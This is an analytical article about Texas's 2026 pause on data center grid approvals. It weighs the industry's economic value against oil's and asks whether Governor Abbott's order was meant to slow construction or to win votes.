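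Local control over data centers has support in both parties. James Talarico, a Democratic nominee for statewide office, campaigned on letting communities approve or reject data centers, The Texas Tribune reported. Hinojosa called for new state laws before any more data centers are approved, so as governor she may well sign a bill that gives counties more control. But such a bill could easily go to the Senate's local government committee, which Bettencourt chairs.

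Lawmakers could also take power away from cities. Landeros told Ma that the Legislature would probably decide whether to strengthen counties or stop cities from passing bans like the one in San Marcos, depending on how voters react. Bettencourt has already suggested changing the law if cities overuse their zoning powers.

The registration and direct reliability rules that Gleeson requested from the Legislature would help the PUCT manage the grid, but they would not let it or a county refuse a data center for being too close to a house. Lawmakers would have to grant that power in a separate bill and decide who gets it. If they choose counties, they will also need to protect them from lawsuits like the one against Hill County, or small counties may be afraid to use the power.

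## Whether data centers could be worth more to Texas than oil

Trump objected to refusing data centers mainly because it costs money. He told Punchbowl News that the industry "could be bigger than oil" for Texas, and that other communities wanted it. Months before the pause, at the first Texas House hearing on data centers, Haynes Strader of the developer Skybox had already called them "the next iteration of, kind of, the oil boom", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Developers pitch data centers’ benefits to Texas lawmakers in committee hearing*.

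Trump did not explain what he meant by "bigger", which could refer to investment, sales, jobs, wages or public revenue. He also said "could be", so showing that oil is ahead today would not disprove his claim.

### Investment and sales

Developers signed $10.9 billion of data center construction contracts in Texas in 2025, or 5.7 percent of all construction in the state, according to *Regional Economy Twists and Turns* (Orrenius and Leigh, 2026). The two economists work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which has no stake in the industry. They found that data center work was helping to offset a slump in home building.

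The 2026 total could be much larger. Two state filings, Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Abilene Building 9* (2025) and *Abilene Building 10* (2025), list the cost of each building as $6.3 billion. The combined $12.6 billion is more than the total for contracts across the whole state in 2025. Oil companies also spend heavily on Texas wells each year, but they usually report that spending by company or basin rather than by state, so it is hard to say which industry invests more.

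Trump's case is strongest on sales. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing can earn about $1.76 billion a month, Utility Dive reported, which is about $21 billion a year. Texas produced a record 5.85 million barrels of oil a day in July 2025. A year of production at that rate would be worth about $147 billion at the 2025 fiscal year's average price of $69.03 a barrel (Texas Comptroller, 2025). Seven gigawatts of fully rented AI capacity would bring in about as much.

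BNEF expects more than 17 GW of data centers on the ERCOT grid by 2030. If 60 percent of that were for AI, it would earn about $215 billion a year. But with oil near $105 a barrel in May 2026, during the war with Iran, a year's production at the same rate would have been worth $224 billion.

Much less of the revenue from data centers than from oil stays in Texas. The most expensive part of an AI data center is its chips, which are mostly made in Asia. Orrenius and Leigh's figures show American imports of computers and electronics rising 33 percent in a year while total imports fell. Much of the remaining revenue goes to technology companies and investors in other states. Oil companies also have outside shareholders, but the owners of the Texas land they drill, including the state, collect royalties.

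Economists usually measure an industry's output by the value it adds, which excludes what it buys from others. The data center industry's trade group paid the accounting firm PwC for the best-known study of the industry. A summary, Data Center Coalition's *2026 PwC Report* (2026), puts the industry's contribution to national output at $927 billion in 2024, including its suppliers and the spending of workers at both. Texas had about a tenth of the jobs in PwC's count, so its share of the output may have been around $90 billion.

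The oil industry's trade group also uses a broad measure. Texas Border Business reported its claim that oil and gas make up 31 percent of the state's private economy, which would be more than $700 billion. Both groups have reason to count generously, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between their figures.

### Jobs and wages

Data centers directly employed 103,700 Texans in 2024, according to PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). That figure may be too high, because it works out to about 310 people for each of the 335 operating sites in the Tribune's count, more than Meta expects to employ at its $10 billion campus in El Paso. PwC probably included many people who work for data-processing companies but not in a data center.

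The Texas Oil & Gas Association's *2025 Energy & Economic Impact Report* counted 495,500 employees at oil and gas companies, including refineries and pipelines. Exploration and production alone employed 196,400 people in September 2026, nearly twice PwC's figure for data centers.

PwC's study also doesn't show data centers catching up with oil. Direct employment was flat from 2023 to 2024, during a building boom. The wider total, which adds jobs supported by suppliers and workers' spending, rose by about 54,000 to 428,660. About 90 percent of that increase came from capital spending, such as construction and equipment, so those jobs last only as long as companies keep building.

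Texas Business for Tomorrow, a campaign by the state's chamber of commerce, advertises the total number of jobs without separating construction jobs from permanent ones. M. Ray Perryman, a Texas economist who has analyzed dozens of data center projects and generally favors them, is more careful. In *Powering Progress* (2026), he calls the boost from construction "substantial, though transitory".

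The permanent workforce is small because a finished data center needs mainly technicians, guards and maintenance crews.

| Campus | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, El Paso | $10 billion | Up to 4,000 | About 300 |
| CloudBurst, Guadalupe County | $14.5 billion | Not given | 480 |

The El Paso figures come from the National Taxpayers Union's *The Next Texas Boom Is Quieter but It's Still a Boom*, which also compares data centers to oil. The other figures come from The Real Deal's *CloudBurst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). Texas would need more than 800 additional campuses like CloudBurst's before data centers employed as many people as oil and gas. The Tribune counted at least 248 planned sites of all sizes.

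Wages do not make up for data centers' smaller workforce. Oil and gas workers earned an average of $133,095 in 2025, for a total payroll of about $66 billion. If PwC's count of data center jobs is right, data centers would have to pay an average of $636,000 a year to match that payroll.

### Taxes and royalties

Oil and gas companies paid $27 billion in state and local taxes and state royalties in fiscal 2025, according to the Texas Oil & Gas Association. In April, the Texas Association of Business claimed in *TAB Provides Testimony to Texas House State Affairs Interim Committee* (2026) that data centers generate more than $3 billion a year in state and local taxes, about a ninth of the oil and gas total. The association lobbies for the industry, so its figure is unlikely to be an underestimate. The state's tax on oil production alone raised $5.38 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the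 Texas Comptroller (2025).

BNEF's forecast implies that Texas has about 9 GW of data centers now. If their tax payments rose in proportion to capacity, the state would need roughly 80 GW to collect as much from data centers as it does from oil and gas. That is most of the 100 GW that developers have planned, and nearly five times what BNEF expects by 2030.

Texas collects so much from oil partly by choice. It taxes oil production at 4.6 percent of the oil's value, and it owns some of the land. It has no similar tax on computing, exempts the servers from sales tax, and does not tax the engineers' salaries. If Texas took 4.6 percent of BNEF's figure for AI revenue, each gigawatt of data centers would bring in about $970 million a year.

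Lichtenberg reported that Virginia moved in that direction in 2026 by taxing the energy data centers use. A tax that heavy might drive companies away from Texas, but it shows that the value of data centers to the public depends a lot on the Legislature, not just on how many the state accepts.

One advantage of data centers is that their taxes do not follow the price of oil. Texas collected $378 million from its oil production tax in March 2026 (Texas Comptroller, *State Sales Tax Revenue Totaled $4 Billion in March*, 2026) and a record $736 million in June (Texas Comptroller, *State Sales Tax Revenue Totaled $4.2 Billion in June*, 2026). A second large source of revenue would help in a bad year for oil, even if it never brought in more than oil does.

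### What one campus brings to Abilene

Local governments have more to gain than the state does. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (The Perryman Group, 2025) estimates the effects of the eight-building Stargate campus in Abilene. The city's development corporation, which recruits businesses, supplied the construction costs and details of operations. The estimates exclude purchases that developers would probably make outside the area.

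| Effect on the Abilene area | During construction, in total | Each year afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, including suppliers and local spending | 31,050 job-years | 2,350 jobs |
| Local output | $3.5 billion | $331 million |
| Sales tax to the city | $27.2 million | $2.5 million |
| Property tax after abatements | Not estimated | $208 million |

A job-year is one person working for one year, so an electrician who works for three years counts as three job-years. Oracle, which is developing the campus with OpenAI, expects 1,000 long-term jobs. The larger figure of 2,350 also includes jobs in power supply and in local shops and services.

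The study estimated that the campus would add about $16.6 billion to the value of commercial property. Local output during construction was about a fifth of that, because much of the money goes to equipment from elsewhere. Once the campus is running, its 1.2 GW of AI capacity would earn about $25 billion a year at BNEF's rate, and local output would be a little over 1 percent of that.

Property tax is the main benefit. Of the $208 million a year, $167 million would go to the school district, $22 million to the city and $20 million to Taylor County. The school district had been collecting about $61.5 million.

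*Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports that Abilene's city council granted the campus an 85 percent tax abatement. Without it, the city would have collected about $124 million a year from the campus instead of $19 million. The study's figures imply that the county gave up around 80 percent, or $72 million a year. This is lost revenue only if the developers would have come to Abilene without the tax breaks, which nobody outside the companies knows.

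The school district will not keep all of its $167 million either. Texas gives a district less state aid when its property wealth rises, and can require the district to send some of its local tax revenue to the state. Much of the money will therefore help the state budget rather than Abilene's schools.

Even so, Abilene's receipts are comparable to what some places get from oil. TXOGA reports that the school district with the most oil and gas property tax, Pecos-Barstow-Toyah in West Texas, received $309 million, less than twice what Abilene's district would get from one campus. Reeves County, which received the most of any county, got $109 million. Taylor County would have come close to that if it had charged the full tax. Trump's promise that "a lot of money" comes to a community that accepts a data center is true of Abilene, though more so for the local treasury than for the average household.

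By August 2026 the average rent in Abilene was almost $2,600 a month, up nearly 50 percent in a year, after about 9,000 construction workers arrived in a city already short of housing. A shelter worker told Hunt and colleagues that many more families were asking for help, though he was not sure the data center was the cause. A brewery had noticeably more customers, but staff at a theater, a coffee shop and a delicatessen had seen no difference. Rents may ease when the construction workers leave, but local businesses will also lose much of the extra trade.

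The tax revenue may also shrink. Servers lose value within a few years, and the property tax on them falls too unless the owner keeps buying new ones. The Texas Spur's *Dickens County taxpayers to see 20% cut* describes a rural county where a former bitcoin mine, now being converted for AI, is helping to lower residents' taxes. It also warns that tax rates could later climb steeply as the equipment depreciates. An oil county faces a similar decline when its wells run down, so this is more a reason for a county to save some of the money than a difference from oil.

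### What BloombergNEF said the pause would cost

Trump's argument also depends on whether Texas loses this money by making companies wait. The most quoted evidence is an analysis that BNEF published on August 5, two days after Abbott's order. According to POWER's *Batch Zero*, the analysis found that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects, nearly 20 percent of everything planned in the country.

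That figure measures how many projects the order affected. BNEF had not expected most of them to open soon. More than 70 percent of the Texas capacity it tracks was at an early stage, and before the pause it expected only about 8.25 GW of new data centers on the ERCOT grid by 2030.

BNEF's estimate of lost revenue is based on much less capacity. It expected data centers to add about 1.2 GW between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. Assuming that 60 percent of the delayed capacity was for AI, it put the loss at up to $8 billion by the end of that period. At $1.76 billion per gigawatt a month, 60 percent of 1.2 GW would earn about $1.3 billion a month, so delaying all of that AI capacity by a little over six months would lose $8 billion.

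*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) gives a higher BNEF figure of up to $15 billion. Assuming that all of the capacity is for AI would raise the $8 billion figure only to about $13 billion, so the $15 billion figure is probably also based on a longer delay.

BNEF's $8 billion figure is a reasonable warning to investors, but it measures revenue for data center companies, not for Texas. The Abilene campus has the same 1.2 GW of capacity, and eight months of its property tax would be about $139 million, less than 2 percent of BNEF's figure. Even $139 million overstates the loss, because Texas taxes property on its January 1 value, whether or not it is in use. The state would lose much more if companies canceled their projects or moved them out of Texas.

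### Projects canceled, moved or continued

As of December 5, no developer had publicly said that the pause led it to move a Texas project to another state. According to Lichtenberg, the governor's office said in August that at least one company had abandoned its plans rather than meet the new requirements. That company was probably Diode, which withdrew its Henderson County project in July, before the pause began.

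There are more examples of companies staying. By late August, Abbott had announced that CoreWeave, Power House Data Centers and Emergent Data Centers would comply with his standards. After the election, the developer Giga Energy was still promoting Project Clay, a data center with about 300 jobs, and saying it fit Hinojosa's proposals, according to Energy Capital HTX. Most developers had also answered ERCOT's questions by November, which they would have had little reason to do if they were leaving.

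This evidence would leave out any company that was choosing between Texas and Arizona in September and picked Arizona without telling anyone. Four months is also a short time to move a project that takes years to plan. Rhett Bennett, who runs the developer Black Mountain, told lawmakers before the pause that speed was "of the essence" and that other states were competing for the same business.

The federal Energy Information Administration expected the pause to have a large effect on timing. On August 11 it cut its forecast for growth in Texas electricity demand in 2027 from 14 percent to 6 percent, citing the pause, as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *Texas Just Discovered It Has a Veto Over the AI Build* (2026). The cut amounts to several gigawatts of demand, more than BNEF's 1.2 GW would suggest. But the agency made the forecast nine days before ERCOT set its December target, and demand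 delayed past 2027 may still appear in 2028.

Companies that wanted to leave also had fewer welcoming places to go than Trump implied. New York had halted new data center approvals for up to a year. Pennsylvania's governor ordered in August that data centers get local approval before receiving building permits. Lichtenberg cites a count of eight states that passed laws in 2026 to reduce data center subsidies, with 17 more considering it. Texas still had cheap land, a large power industry and a shorter wait to connect to the grid than most of the country.

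Lawyers for the industry disagreed about how serious the delay was. Seyfarth told clients that the only uncertainty was when they would get power. Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned that the order would disrupt projects already under way and their contracts. A developer that has promised a tenant power by a certain date may owe compensation or lose the tenant. Both firms can be right, because a company with a finished building loses much more from a four-month wait than one that has just bought land.

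### Whether the audit helps serious developers

Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data firm Enverus, argued that the pause would hardly hurt the industry. In *Texas Data Center Moratorium*, he estimated that only about 12 GW of the data center demand in the queue was very likely to be real. He expected well-funded developers to pass the audit easily and speculative projects to drop out. He also thought uncertainty about the grid would push more companies to build their own power plants.

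If he is right, the audit could make money for serious developers, because real projects may get their power sooner if ERCOT's study includes fewer speculative ones. At BNEF's rate, a 400 MW AI data center that reached full power a year earlier would gain about $8.4 billion in revenue, more than BNEF's $8 billion estimate for the whole pause. Nobody can say yet whether this will happen, because ERCOT has not announced how many projects it will remove.

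Kearl was too relaxed about the delay, however. He wrote that ERCOT would keep moving qualified projects through Batch Zero in the meantime, but ERCOT delayed that study. He also wrote that nobody serious would lose sleep, but 17 projects as serious as any in Texas were waiting only for permission to switch on. ERCOT had already studied them, so clearing out speculative rivals did little for them, and they were still waiting in December.

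Developers that still need the Batch Zero study could gain more from a delay and would lose less. They could not have switched on before 2028 anyway, so they can accept a delay of a few months if it gets them a larger or earlier share of the grid. Texas could have given them that benefit by checking their claims while letting the 17 finished projects connect.

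## Whether the pause was meant to slow construction or to win an election

Holding back 17 finished data centers did little to clean up ERCOT's queue. Abbott's critics said he did it because he was three months from an election and data centers had become unpopular.

The timing is consistent with an electoral motive. On July 24, FOX 26 Houston reported Hinojosa's call for a moratorium. On July 30, a Fox News poll put Abbott one point ahead of her, in a state that had last elected a Democratic governor in 1990, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). Abbott ordered the pause four days later.

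### The charge that it was for show

Jim Henson of the Texas Politics Project thought both Abbott and the companies were acting for an audience. "It's all very performative, it's performative on everybody's part," he told The Texas Tribune. Abbott wanted votes and the companies wanted to keep building, and Henson expected their announcements to look different after the election.

In July, the Gina Hinojosa campaign's *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) had already blamed Abbott for a "Wild West of data centers". After he ordered the pause, Hinojosa said he had taken millions from the industry's executives and was "desperately seeking their help to save his own political career", Inside Climate News reported. She was running for governor, so the election influenced her timing too.

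Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner, called Abbott's policy "a dog and pony show" meant to ease pressure on Abbott before the vote. The San Antonio Current quoted the remark in July, so he was referring to the June directive. Miller had a grievance because Abbott had endorsed the man who beat him in the Republican primary. He was at least as critical of the August directive.

Critics could also point out that ERCOT had been planning similar checks and that the audit would end after the election. The timing is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ERCOT chose the December date and a governor who wanted campaign material might have preferred a list of rejected projects in October. But finishing in December spared Abbott from having to approve or refuse anyone before the vote.

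The pause may also have begun when it did for a reason unrelated to the election. ERCOT was due to classify the Batch Zero projects on August 7, so anyone who wanted the checks done first had to act that week. That deadline doesn't explain why Abbott also stopped finished data centers, which were not waiting for a classification.

The critics' best evidence may be that Abbott did not call a special session. Hinojosa, Miller and Public Citizen all wanted one because a law passed in the regular session would be "nearly a year away from having any impact", as Public Citizen put it in KEDT's *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026). Abbott had called two special sessions on other subjects in the summer of 2025. A session on data centers would have forced divided Republicans to vote on the industry just before an election, while a letter to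 regulators required no votes.

### The meeting in December 2025

Politico reported on October 27 that Abbott's top staff had held a closed-door meeting with large technology and transmission companies on December 16, 2025, about building out the grid. Political Wire's *Greg Abbott Made Texas the ‘Epicenter’ of Data Centers* (2026) quotes the account. Documents listed representatives of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia as "confirmed" to attend, along with the state's head electricity regulator and its grid manager. Two days after the meeting, Texas announced major changes to give data centers faster access to the grid.

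Abbott's sympathy for the industry was already public by the time of the meeting, because he had praised it beside Google's executives a month earlier. His office then changed direction quickly, with the June directive coming less than six months after the meeting.

Requests for power more than doubled between October 2025 and April, and public opinion turned against data centers over roughly the same period. Either change could explain the reversal, because Abbott would have had a new reason to act by June whether he was worried about the grid or about votes.

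### Evidence that Abbott meant it

Abbott's restrictions burdened investors and builders as well as the owners of the 17 finished data centers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, told investors and builders to check whether their contracts allowed for a change in the law or let a party withdraw. They would not need this advice if the order had no practical effect.

Beth Garza, ERCOT's former independent watchdog, told KEDT that the directive was "very disruptive and, frankly, that's probably the point". But she doubted that Abbott could enforce everything he was asking for without new laws. Both comments seem right. He could stop grid connections, at least for a while, but had much less power over noise or the use of farmland.

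Abbott had also requested data center rules in June, before Hinojosa called for a moratorium, so he wasn't simply copying her in August. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) described his requests as notable in a state known for lax regulation of business. The timing does not rule out an electoral motive, since he was already campaigning in June.

Miller's account of the motive is harder to reconcile with the August pause. He said that Abbott had given data center donors "a wink and a nod", leaving them time to finish their projects before the Legislature could restrict them. That was a fair criticism of the June directive, which left most of the new restrictions to lawmakers in 2027. But the August pause fell hardest on the companies closest to opening.

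The September order on environmental permits gives the critics more support. Baddour reports that Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, including 11 approvals of stormwater coverage. In 14 other cases, regulators had fast-tracked applications or assigned engineers to them. Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied that the order covered approving permits, not processing them, and that "no permits have been approved". The TCEQ then suspended 17 construction approvals, which is hard to reconcile with his statement.

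The approvals look more like carelessness than a plan. The agency was using an automated filing system, so some approvals probably went through without anyone reviewing them. Still, Abbott's office apparently did not check whether the agency was carrying out a widely publicized order.

### What the companies promised

By about August 13, at least 43 companies had publicly supported the audit, including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Hinojosa took their support as proof that the rules were harmless to them. When companies cheer for rules, she said, "you know the rules were written for them, not for Texans".

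Companies might also cheer for other reasons. Many of the 43 had projects in ERCOT's queue and needed the goodwill of regulators whom Abbott had appointed. Michael Jewell, a lawyer who has represented large industrial companies, told the Tribune that data center companies were already working on many of these problems because of the public backlash. Strict checks could also rid well-funded developers of speculative rivals, so a rule that rich companies support may still be strict, though mainly for others.

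The promises themselves were broad:

- Meta wrote in a blog post that it was committed to strengthening communities and "paying our own way".
- OpenAI told Abbott in a letter on August 7 that it would follow his standards, and that they reflected what it was already doing.
- The Data Center Coalition wrote that it shared his commitment to protecting household bills, the grid and water.

Google and Amazon also pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use, according to Weber (2026) in *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation*. Patel (2026) reported in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* that smaller operators followed, including Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara.

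If OpenAI was already meeting the standards, its promise changed nothing about how it builds data centers. Abbott's spokesman cited such announcements as proof that "What Governor Abbott is doing is working". The announcements would be better proof if a company had said what it would now do differently, such as replacing a cooling tower or moving a site away from houses.

One of the standards would have cost the companies a lot. EnergyCapitalHTX describes it as ending reliance on taxpayer-funded incentives. A company that took this literally would give up its sales tax exemption, but none is known to have offered to do so. Weeks earlier, the Data Center Coalition had warned senators against fully repealing the exemption.

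Nobody could enforce commitments made in a blog post or a letter to the governor. Texas could hold companies to some of them through the PUCT's proposed cost rules, if they are adopted, but most of the rest would need legislation. Eduardo Leal, Abbott's campaign press secretary, said that Abbott would work with lawmakers to "codify these commonsense standards into law", according to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*, but Abbott will be out of office a week after the legislative session opens.

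### The industry's donations

Texas does not limit how much an individual can give to a candidate for state office. In *Greg Abbott raked in $9 million from data center donors*, Mahajan and Goldenstein (2026) checked the affiliations of everyone who had given Abbott or Hinojosa at least $25,000 since July 2025. They found that donors with ties to data centers gave about 13 percent of the money Abbott raised in that time. Of the money from these donors, a little over half, $4.9 million, came from people and companies that develop, own or operate data centers. The rest came from donors with indirect financial ties.

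Abbott received $1.5 million from these donors in June, the month of his first directive. After the pause he received another $2.8 million, his largest monthly total from the industry. The two sums make up almost half of the $9 million. The developer Rhett Bennett and his company, Black Mountain, together gave $1 million.

The donors may have given because the pause worried them, rather than because they knew it was harmless. A developer waiting for a grid connection has good reason to want a hearing with the governor. Donations also tend to rise as an election approaches, whatever the candidates do. Abbott started the year with $105 million, according to *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* (Lee, 2026), so he had little need of the money.

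The industry and its allies also spent on other Texas races. NOTUS's *Ken Paxton’s Political Operation Rakes In Data Center Donations* covered donations supporting the Republican candidate for the U.S. Senate, and the San Antonio Current gave the total. KERA News' *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026) reported a much larger gift to a group supporting his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. The amounts below cover different periods and kinds of donor, so they are not a ranking.

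| Who benefited | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Abbott | About $9 million | Donors with direct or indirect ties to data centers |
| Ken Paxton | At least $448,000 through June | Executives and political committees of data center companies and their investors |
| Lone Star Rising, a group supporting Talarico | $10 million | Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn cofounder who has spoken in favor of data centers |
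| Candidates in the March state primaries | $1.3 million | Meta |

These donations did not reliably buy friendly policies. Paxton proposed banning AI data centers in rural areas and repealing their tax breaks, and Talarico wanted the industry regulated. The candidates Meta backed did not always win, either. The company spent $495,000 on advertising for Kelly Hancock, who lost the Republican primary for comptroller, though 10 of the 11 legislative candidates it backed advanced to November.

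### Polls and the rural vote

In June, the University of Texas at Austin and the Texas Politics Project asked Texans about building data centers in their own communities. Inside Climate News reported that 56 percent were opposed, including 42 percent who were strongly opposed. Among rural respondents, 62 percent were opposed, at least half of them strongly.

The poll question was about a nearby data center, not a statewide pause. Someone could dislike having one down the road and still want the industry in Texas, which was roughly Abbott's position. The poll also doesn't show how many people would choose a governor based on this issue.

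Republicans had electoral reasons to worry about data centers. The Texas Tribune found that most of the data centers planned or under construction were in state House districts that had voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024. The Fox News poll found that Abbott's lead was smaller among rural Texans, whom Republicans usually win easily, than it was overall. Mark Jones, a political scientist at Rice University, suggested to KEDT that Abbott may have been trying to raise Republican turnout in those areas.

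### What the election result shows

Hinojosa had 56 percent in the election-night count, at least 12 points more than Abbott, who had led by one point in the July poll. If he meant the pause to win him re-election, it failed. But he might have lost by more without it, and voters who wanted a halt could choose a candidate offering a longer one.

It is much harder to say whether data centers decided the race. No known exit poll by early December tied the result to the issue, and Abbott had been governor for almost 12 years, which gave voters plenty else to judge him on. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher from Burnet County, told a House committee in August that he had always voted Republican. "I have never voted for a Democrat," he said. "I'm about to." He was complaining about a power line that would cross his family's land, and the pause did not stop that line.

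The example of one rancher cannot explain a 12-point margin. A better test would compare the shift toward the Democrats after 2022 in places near planned data centers with the shift in similar places without any. Even a large difference would show only that the issue hurt Abbott, not how the pause affected his vote.

### What Abbott did after losing

Ten days after the November 3 election, Abbott's office cleared the way for environmental permits. His September letter had told the TCEQ to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", but the November notice said only that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, according to The Gilmer Mirror. ERCOT's report was still almost four weeks away.

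Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen objected that the TCEQ was issuing permits without sharing the results with communities or explaining how it would use them. This is the strongest evidence of an electoral motive, at least for the September order, because Abbott would have had good reason to wait for the findings if he had wanted regulators to use them.

Abbott left the pause in grid approvals in place after it could no longer win him votes, which suggests he meant it to slow construction. He may have believed in the pause, or he may simply have let ERCOT finish a job it had nearly completed. His successor also wanted approvals to stay paused, so lifting the pause might have gained developers only a few weeks.

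Hinojosa will have to decide how long her own moratorium should last. In *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, Foxhall (2026) describes it as lasting until the Legislature meets in January. Read literally, that means it would end on January 12, a week before she takes office. Her campaign promise to keep approvals paused until lawmakers pass new laws makes more sense, but the pause could then last many months.

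### Telling motive from effect

Abbott's emails from June and July would be better evidence of his motive than his public statements. If regulators had told him they couldn't trust developers' paperwork and needed more time, that would suggest he was responding to concerns about the grid. The pause would look more like a response to Hinojosa if his campaign staff proposed it after the Fox News poll. Both could have happened, and restricting an industry in response to voters' anger is also part of a governor's job.

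ERCOT's December report can help show whether the audit was worth the delay, but it cannot establish Abbott's motive. Whatever his motive, the audit will have improved the Batch Zero study if ERCOT disqualifies 100 projects that had exaggerated their progress. If ERCOT disqualifies only three, the 17 finished data centers will have waited for very little benefit.
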